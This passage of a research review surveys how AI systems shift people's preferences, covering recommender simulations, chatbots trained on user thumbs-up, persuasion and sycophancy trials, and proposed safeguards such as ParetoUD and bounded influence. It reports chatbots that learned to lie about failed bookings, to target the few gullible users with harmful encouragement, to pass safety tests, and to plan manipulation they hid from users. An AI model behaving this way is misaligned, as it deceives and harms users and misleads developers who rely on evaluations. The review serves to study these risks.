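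In a simulation, the researchers decide how preferences respond to recommendations. The result therefore shows that a common algorithm will exploit such a response if it exists, but not how strongly real people respond. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues relied less on hand-written assumptions by learning from data how preferences change. Before a recommender goes into use, their method estimates how it would shift preferences. They compared these estimates with shifts they defined as safe, such as those that would occur under random recommendations, and trained recommenders with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. The penalised systems stayed significantly closer to them. The users were still simulated, and with real users the researchers could check only predicted behaviour, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

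### Training chatbots on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to language models. Companies have reason to train chatbots on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect and track customer satisfaction. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated some of its replies as especially good or bad, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, though in one setting GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave the ratings.

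The conversations came from 28 scenarios in four settings, with 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | Openings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talks with users who want to do something harmful | 76,800 | Encourage them |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | 12,800 | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice to users unsure about trying something harmful | 25,600 | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
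| Political questions | 12,800 | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The chatbot learned to deceive from honest reports, which are what strategy-proofness is meant to secure. A user who mistakenly believes the trip is booked gives an honest thumbs-up, and so does one who enjoys hearing that their plan is good.

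At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers varied the share who did, and gave each user a description that hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

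Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, chatbots trained this way often scored about the same as before, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. The researchers also added ordinary safety training, as much as 75% of the data. This training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on the tests would have been falsely reassured.

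Another language model then removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead of lying about bookings, for example by raising doubts about the weather. A customer will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but may never suspect the advice that put them off the trip.

The researchers also had one of the therapy chatbots write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their benefit, which it did not state in its messages to them. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence about anything like intent.

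These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they did not measure whether anybody's preferences changed permanently. Most of the gain came from satisfying preferences users already had or from deceiving them. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot's message affects what the user does, and the user's experience of doing it affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. But Williams and colleagues made the harmful choice turn out pleasantly in the short run, which they call unrealistic.

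The results also do not support the prediction that longer horizons make influence more attractive. Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attributed to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve.

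## How far AI systems have been shown to change what people want

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users, and the chatbots learned to flatter and deceive. Researchers have now run many experiments on real people, but few measure what people want. Most ask participants what they believe or how far they agree with a statement, and some record what participants do. Only a handful test whether tastes or values change and stay changed.

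Suppose an AI system talks to a resident about her town's bus budget. Afterwards she may believe that buses cost less than she had thought, agree more strongly that the town should run them, sign a petition for them, or care more about neighbours who cannot drive. Any of these can happen without the others.

| What researchers measure | In the resident's case | Is it a change of type? | Could new information explain it? |
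|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | She thinks a bus costs less | Yes, if it moves the budget she would honestly ask for | Yes |
| Stated attitude | She agrees more that the town should run a bus | Probably, if she means it | Often |
| Behaviour | She signs the petition | Not necessarily, since she may have wanted a bus all along | Sometimes, but a reminder might be enough |
| Lasting taste or value | Months later, she still cares more about neighbours who cannot drive | Yes | Less easily |

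The last column matters because information can move a rational listener only so far, while a change of taste has no such limit.

### Debate champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was a person or one of several AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

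Ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models raised it by about 13. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters raised agreement by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

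The AI models were probably more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in agreement better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

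So people's attitudes changed because they took in information, or what they thought was information. But the limit on how far information can persuade assumes a listener like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who knows that the prosecutor must report the findings truthfully and allows for his motives. The limit doesn't protect people who cannot tell true claims from false ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

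The researchers also built a scoring model from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Developers can therefore optimise a model directly for changing people's minds. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

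When the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics, the effect grew by only 0.4 points on average. These conversations were with strangers, and an AI system that has interacted with someone for years might have a larger effect.

Much of the effect fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI models. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A 1.9-point shift ten months after a single conversation is still surprising, and it is hard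 to explain as participants trying to please the researchers.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment in the 2026 series, participants received a £1 bonus and, after a chat of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI model increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect from either persuader. If the conversation had made people lastingly more generous or fonder of the charity, they should have given more the second time too.

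In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI model that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, and neither experiment showed a significant correlation between the two effects. With so few versions, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and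 increased signatures mainly among people who already did.

A supporter who signs has the same preferences as before, so this kind of influence changes who takes part rather than what they want. It can also change the result of a strategy-proof rule. In the budget vote with ideals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, an AI system could raise the median from 30 to 40 by persuading two abstainers whose ideal is 50 to vote, even though everyone would vote honestly and nobody's preferences would change.

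Shopping choices show preferences more directly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot, and the researchers varied how it promoted the sponsored books.

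| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

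Anyone who noticed no bias counted as having an accuracy of zero. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people steered by a chatbot valued their books about as much as the others did. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that faced a persuasive chatbot, and by about 1 point in the search group.

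This is a rough test of whether people endorse a preference once they know where it came from, and most of those who had kept their book still did. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. But about two-thirds of participants took the dollar the first time, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Most participants evidently valued their chosen book at less than a dollar, and a small push is enough to switch someone from one such book to another. The jump in choices from 22% to 61% could therefore come from changes in value of well under a dollar each. Changes that small would hardly affect the seller's revenue in a second-price auction for the books.

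### Values and moral judgements

Some AI systems influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, according to independent judges, and so did their answers to a later survey.

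Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, review later work on biased writing assistants. Most participants did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. The suggestions also changed opinions more when they appeared as people wrote than when people only read them. This may be because people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written, which would not require them to learn anything about the subject.

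Their own experiment tested whether chatbots can shift people's values when instructed to help them think without recommending anything or advocating any value. In each of three rounds, 200 US adults advised a person facing a real dilemma and then completed a standard psychological questionnaire about values. In the second round, some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text about it that drew on the same three models.

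Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals, especially power and achievement, relative to their obligations to others. They differed from people who had only read by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. The difference had nearly vanished by the end of the third round, which involved no AI. The conversation probably changed which values people had in mind while giving advice, rather than their underlying values.

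A temporary shift like this does not matter if a rule collects reports a week later, but it does if the rule collects them in the same conversation. If a town let residents discuss the budget with a chatbot and then vote in the same window, the rule would count whatever priorities the chat had made more prominent. All three companies' chatbots moved people in the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out across an electorate.

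The strongest claim about lasting change comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, most of them in their early twenties, to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient judgement if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. When the same people talked to a chatbot about unrelated topics, their ratings of other acts did not change.

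These effects are large, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. People who give something an extreme rating tend to rate it more moderately the second time, with or without a chatbot, and here the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle. The comparison ratings were a mixture of high and low, averaging 5.4 at the start, so their average could have stayed flat even if individual ratings had drifted towards the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this out. A larger experiment that chose the chatbot's direction at random would settle the question. People also don't accept all the moral advice an AI gives them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom followed advice that the AI justified badly.

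### Weeks of flattery and companionship

People usually need more than one conversation to acquire a taste, so trials that last for weeks are more informative. Several concern *sycophantic* chatbots, which agree with users more than the facts or good sense justify. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

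Flattery can make people more confident without giving them better evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that offers only examples that fit the user's theory. Even a perfectly rational user who treats these examples as ordinary evidence becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. In an experiment, 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model while trying to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers became 5.4 points more confident on average.

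Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants either consulted a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters in 12 sessions, or had no chatbot. At the start, most people preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than a chatbot. That preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a 7-point scale, among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people as before.

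Both differences are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in ordinary use may be even smaller. But many people use chatbots for much longer than three weeks, and people seem to like being flattered. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

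The clearest evidence of a new taste comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or talking about itself. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

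At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a parallel trial where each person had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference a month later.

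People therefore came to want more of something they were enjoying less, a bit like the viewer whose Monday gambling stream makes her want another on Tuesday. New information cannot easily explain this, since they had learned that the chatbot was less fun than it first seemed. Kirk and colleagues measured only stated intentions, at the end of the month, so it is unclear how long the new wish would have lasted after the conversations ended.

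In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants were less lonely after four weeks with a chatbot, but they also spent less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

### Recommendation feeds

The largest field experiments on influence concern social media feeds, and their best-known results are null. During the 2020 US election, a team led by Andrew Guess replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, a team led by Brendan Nyhan cut the content that Facebook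 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Both teams published in 2023.

These experiments show what happens when people who have used an algorithmic feed for years stop using it for three months. Stopping may not undo the feed's earlier effects. Critics also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms around the election, so the comparison was not with the normal feed.

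Later experiments on X found changes in users' political attitudes. In one published in 2025, a team led by Tiziano Piccardi used a browser tool to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points out of 100. In another, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues, but their party allegiance did not change. People who switched the other way did not become less conservative, partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

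This asymmetry could explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. It also makes the no-influence baseline hard to observe, because turning off a system doesn't show what its users would have been like if it had never run. None of these four experiments tested whether a feed gives people new tastes in what to watch or buy, the effect that the simulated recommenders learned to exploit.

### Small shifts in many people or large shifts in a few

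How well a rule withstands influence depends on whether many people shift slightly or a few change completely, and an average effect is consistent with either. An average shift of 13 points could come from everybody moving by 13, or from 13 people in 100 moving from 0 to 100.

Most of the evidence suggests small shifts across many people. In the debater experiments, the AI models were more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and their advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined. The effects of flattery over three weeks were no stronger among people who had few social ties, were agreeable or trusted AI more.

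Among participants who at first opposed the position their persuader argued for, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. These switches don't necessarily reflect large changes of opinion, since someone who starts at 45 on the scale needs to move only a few points to change sides. In a yes-or-no vote, small shifts among people near the middle have the same effect as a few people changing their minds completely.

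The main sign that AI systems change a minority of people more than others comes from companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot over the month while liking it less. Some of these participants used cold versions of the chatbot, so relationship-seeking behaviour cannot have caused every case. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if those people also talked about personal matters instead of politics.

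Rarer and more serious changes would not show up in trials of this size. If a chatbot profoundly changed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,364 people would probably include none of those users. Teng and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, and the same rate in a service of that size would mean 90,000 people.

There are several other reasons these results may not apply to a system that people consult every day. Participants were paid for their attention, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or each fades like the last. Models also change quickly, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training were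 3.5 points apart.

None of these experiments had participants bid in an auction or vote under a strategy-proof rule after being influenced, and none measured preferences in the form these rules use, such as an ideal budget or a monetary value for each outcome. The bounds on how far influence can move a rule's outcome depend on the largest change in any one person's preferences, but these experiments mostly report averages.

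## Guarantees that allow for influence

A designer can't use strategy-proofness to decide which changes in people's preferences to avoid. To address such changes, researchers have proposed objectives, limits and proofs for AI systems. Some of these remove the system's incentive to influence people, others forbid influence, and others allow it under certain conditions.

The auction and Bob's conspiracy theories test whether a proposal stops influence that people would object to. A useful guarantee should also allow good teaching. Suppose a tutoring system has three sessions with a pupil who doesn't care for mathematics. In each session it can set puzzles, set drills or leave her alone. Either kind of lesson makes her love mathematics from then on, and without one she never will. She would score each session as follows.

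| | Left alone | Puzzles | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she loves mathematics | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Afterwards | −2 | 3 | 5 |

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system whose users' preferences change. The table applies them to Bob, who starts as his usual self, over ten steps, and to the pupil over three sessions.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Pupil | Main fault |
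|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Push | Puzzles, then drills | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Push | Drills only | Ignores what people wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leave alone | Puzzles only | Can hold people to old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have held without the system | Leave alone | Puzzles only | Can still reward harmful influence |
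| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with all influence forbidden | Leave alone | No lessons | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leave alone | Puzzles, then drills | Can still influence, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
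| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Leave alone | Puzzles, with at most one drill | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either leads to influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They use small, invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

Three rows (initial reward, natural shifts reward and ParetoUD) produce sensible recommendations for both Bob and the pupil. But if the pupil had initially scored puzzles at −1 instead of 1, the tutor would leave her alone under all three, even though a single lesson would make her love the subject.

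The privileged reward avoids this if the developer picks the right preferences. One candidate is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person in that state to ask what they want.

### Taking away the incentive

A recommendation affects clicks by changing what the user can click on now, and perhaps by changing what the user will want to click on later. A *path-specific objective* counts the first effect and leaves out the second. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed such objectives in 2022, and Carroll and colleagues group the proposal with the natural shifts reward.

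In the auction, an AI auctioneer with this objective might be scored on the price that B's original value of 8 would have produced, whatever B now bids. A campaign that raised B's value to 9.9 would bring in 9.9 but leave the score at 8, so the auctioneer has no reason to pay for one. It also has no reason to pay for an informative trial, even though a trial would raise the average total value from 10 to 11.

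A system can influence people's preferences even when it has no incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, whose behaviour may still change what people want. Proposals like Farquhar's assume that accidental changes do less harm than changes the system is rewarded for. His group calls a setting where this holds *stable*, and the recommender they simulated was not stable.

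The earlier clickbait example shows how large the accidental harm can be. The reader scored news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but scored everything at 1 just after clickbait. If the site would otherwise have shown only news, the reader's trust would have lasted, so the natural shifts objective counts every piece of clickbait as 8, for a total of 80 over ten steps. The actual reader would score the first piece at 8 and the next nine at 1, for a total of 17. News throughout would have earned 50.

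Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have studied another way to remove the incentive, which is to learn what people want by a method the system can't steer. For example, the system's score could depend on B's value on a fixed date before the two met. Asking B more questions might then improve the system's estimate of that value but could not change the value itself. This brings back the fixed-type assumption because it needs a preference that existed before the system acted, and a pupil who has never thought about mathematics may not have one.

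Serving initial preferences can also cause reward lock-in, as in a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe. A robot helps a player who, besides the score, at first cares only about delivering finished dishes. Putting an onion in a pot would raise the score, but it would also make the player enjoy that task. The robot best satisfies the player's initial preferences by blocking the player from the onions. A tutor with the same objective might keep a pupil away from anything that could broaden her interests. Shortening the system's horizon also has mixed results, since it removes some incentives and creates others, such as the incentive to show clickbait.

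### Forbidding departures from the baseline

Instead of changing what a system earns, developers could forbid it to influence people at all. Write π₀ for the *inaction policy* behind Carroll and colleagues' no-influence baseline. A policy π has no influence if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀),

which means that every possible history of the person's preferences is exactly as likely under both policies. Under the constrained real-time objective, the system may do whatever pleases people most, provided this equation holds.

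The constraint protects Bob and keeps B's value at 8, but it also forbids the trial and every lesson. Because θ can include beliefs and moods, it may even forbid telling people a fact they didn't know. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should usually not count as a change of preference, but this requires a method of learning preferences that can tell the two apart.

The baseline also raises problems. A feed can't do nothing, because it has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait example and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If inaction instead means that the service doesn't exist, its users may go to a rival. If the rival's assistant would have pressed B until the item seemed worth 12, an assistant that does the same leaves B's preferences as they would have been, and every company could excuse itself by pointing at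 the others.

The baseline can be bad even if no company is involved. *Constructive Alignment* notes that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but not for cases where people's existing preferences are developing harmfully, as in addiction. A system that isn't allowed to change how an addiction develops can't help anyone recover from it.

### Requiring every reachable preference to agree

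Carroll and colleagues propose a condition that permits some influence. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that preferences θ would give, on average, to everything that happens under policy π. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

The system's policy must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. ParetoUD adds that no other policy meeting this condition may be better by one of those sets and at least as good by all the others.

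For Bob, only inaction passes, because his usual self would score every push 110 below being left alone. The pupil's tutor has more options. Three sessions of puzzles are worth 3 by her earlier preferences and 9 by her later ones, compared with 0 and −6 for leaving her alone. Two sessions of puzzles and one of drills are worth 0 and 11. Both plans pass, and neither is better by both sets of preferences, so under ParetoUD the tutor may choose either. Leaving her alone meets the first condition but not the second, so *Constructive Alignment* overstates the case when it says that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD.

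Unambiguous desirability never adds one self's scores to another's, so a self gains nothing by multiplying all its scores by ten. This avoids the contest in which Bob's two selves kept outbidding each other. But a self can still gain by exaggerating selectively. Suppose the tutor includes a drill whenever the condition allows it, and the pupil's earlier self prefers three sessions of puzzles. If she claims that a drill is worth −3 instead of −2, the plan with a drill scores −1 and fails the condition, so she gets the puzzles. ParetoUD is therefore not strategy-proof between the selves it protects.

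The guarantee shrinks as the system becomes more able to influence people. Suppose someone values an extra hour of political programmes in their feed at 2, and an hour less at −2. If the system can change the value of an extra hour by up to d, that value can end up anywhere from 2 − d to 2 + d. The guaranteed benefit of adding an hour is the minimum, 2 − d, which is 1.5 when d is 0.5 and zero when d is 2. When d is 3, the extra hour could be worth as little as −1 or as much as 5. Adding an hour would be a loss at −1 and removing one would be a loss at 5, so the system may only leave the balance alone.

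The same happens in general because each new preference the system could bring about adds another test that every policy must pass. The number of existing policies that pass can fall but not rise. Developers who want a useful system under this condition therefore have a reason to make it less persuasive, which is a welcome side effect.

But even selves that nobody intends to create get a veto. A system that could turn a person into a fanatic has to satisfy the fanatic, even if it never uses that ability. Developers could narrow the test to the preferences that would arise under the policy or under inaction. Bob's usual self would still block the pushes, and the feed could add its hour of politics as long as it did not change the viewer's tastes. But the guarantee would then depend on knowing what the system will do, as well as what it could do.

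The condition can also permit influence that looks harmful. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. He would prefer drinking two units to drinking one under every set of preferences he could have, so an AI system following ParetoUD makes him anxious. But the anxious Charlie scores his new life at −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

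In the auction, whether the campaign passes depends on what "inaction" means. The campaign raises B's value to 9.9, which cuts A's gain from 2 to 0.1, and B gets nothing either way. If inaction means holding no auction, A would otherwise have gained 0, so the campaign passes by A's preferences and by every value B could come to have. If inaction means holding the auction without the campaign, the campaign fails, but only if A's preferences count as well as B's. A guarantee given only to B, the person influenced, would miss the harm to A.

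### Governing preference change

Carroll and colleagues suggest that people might score changes in their own preferences directly. These scores could distinguish Bob's case from that of Diana, the tired user whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise. Bob's usual self would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, while Diana might be glad to become more energetic.

A score is a weak protection, though, because later rewards can outweigh it. If Bob's usual self scores his conversion at −1,000, pushing him over ten steps is worth 800 − 1,000 = −200, and leaving him alone is worth 100. But each further step adds 100 to the value of pushing him and only 10 to the value of leaving him alone, so with fourteen or more steps, pushing him is worth more again. A limit that no later score can outweigh avoids this.

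*Constructive Alignment* treats people's preferences and beliefs as among the outcomes of the system's actions. The system maximises an estimate of people's well-being, within limits on how it may change those preferences and beliefs. The paper also separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen frames the options, and holds designers responsible for that design.

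One of its limits, *bounded influence*, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d is the distance between the two. It must stay below a fixed amount at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For a tutoring system, the paper suggests that it could be a human tutor.

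The result for the pupil depends on that choice. Suppose distance is measured from a life without lessons, and her love of mathematics adds 4 each week. With a budget of 100, a craze that lasts two weeks uses 8, but a lasting love exceeds the budget after 25 weeks. The limit would favour a tutor whose lessons have no lasting effect. If distance is instead measured from a life with a human tutor who would have inspired the same love, it is near zero, and the AI tutor can teach freely.

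Comparing expected preferences also misses some changes. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate voter 4 points to the left or 4 to the right, the voter's expected position doesn't move, so Δ(t) is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares all possible histories.

Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that people don't regret what happened, judged by their final preferences. It is met even if Bob ends up a contented conspiracy theorist. *Epistemic integrity* protects him better, because it requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences don't grow, on average. If the conspiracy theories are false, the system may not push them on him, however much he would come to like them. The limit can still allow the system to nudge Diana to exercise, since this need not make her believe anything false. It therefore separates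 two cases that looked identical when the model contained only preferences and scores.

In the auction, epistemic integrity allows an honest trial and forbids covert pressure that relies on false claims. It doesn't stop pressure that simply makes B fond of the item, or a streaming service that gives a viewer a craving for gambling streams, because neither person has to believe anything false. Only the influence budget applies to these cases, and the paper doesn't specify the budget's size, the measure of distance or the baseline.

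The remaining limits are less definite. *Inner coherence* restricts conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and *empowerment* requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The streaming service might violate inner coherence, since the viewer doesn't want to become someone who watches gambling streams every night. But this conflict depends on her Monday wish still being part of her identity on Tuesday, and it disappears if the service changes that too.

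### Mechanism design in alignment

Mechanism design has recently entered alignment research through a different problem, disagreement about how an AI system should behave. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes each option a system can choose by a list of features. Each person n has a vector of weights, θₙ, for those features. A second vector, the system's *impact* ψ, measures how far its choices lean towards each feature compared with random choice. Person n's welfare is the dot product θₙ · ψ.

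The taxation principle holds in this setting too, and each person's menu consists of impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules simple enough to use. One family of rules settles each kind of decision by a vote that counts only which side each person takes, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The family includes simple majority and *random dictatorship*, which decides each case as a randomly chosen person would. The researchers prove that a single fixed model can reproduce the average effect of random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as one likes.

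Ordinary training on human ratings doesn't have this protection. Suppose five raters compare two answers, and rater A mildly prefers the first, picking it 73% of the time. In the paper's model, the trained system gives the first answer as often as the five raters pick it on average. By always picking it, A raises that frequency by 27/5 = 5.4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the training would be strategy-proof if every rater already picked their preferred answer every time, since A would then have no room to exaggerate.

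These rules differ in how they respond to influence. Suppose five residents want a food bank's AI system to favour the neediest sites over the nearest ones. Under a majority rule, an influencer who converts one or two of them changes nothing, but converting a third changes every decision. Under a random dictatorship with equal chances, each conversion changes a fifth of the decisions. The random dictatorship therefore offers a small guarantee that converting k people out of n changes at most k/n of the decisions. But it sometimes follows a majority with weak preferences and greatly harms a minority with strong ones, and in the worst case it achieves almost none of the possible total welfare.

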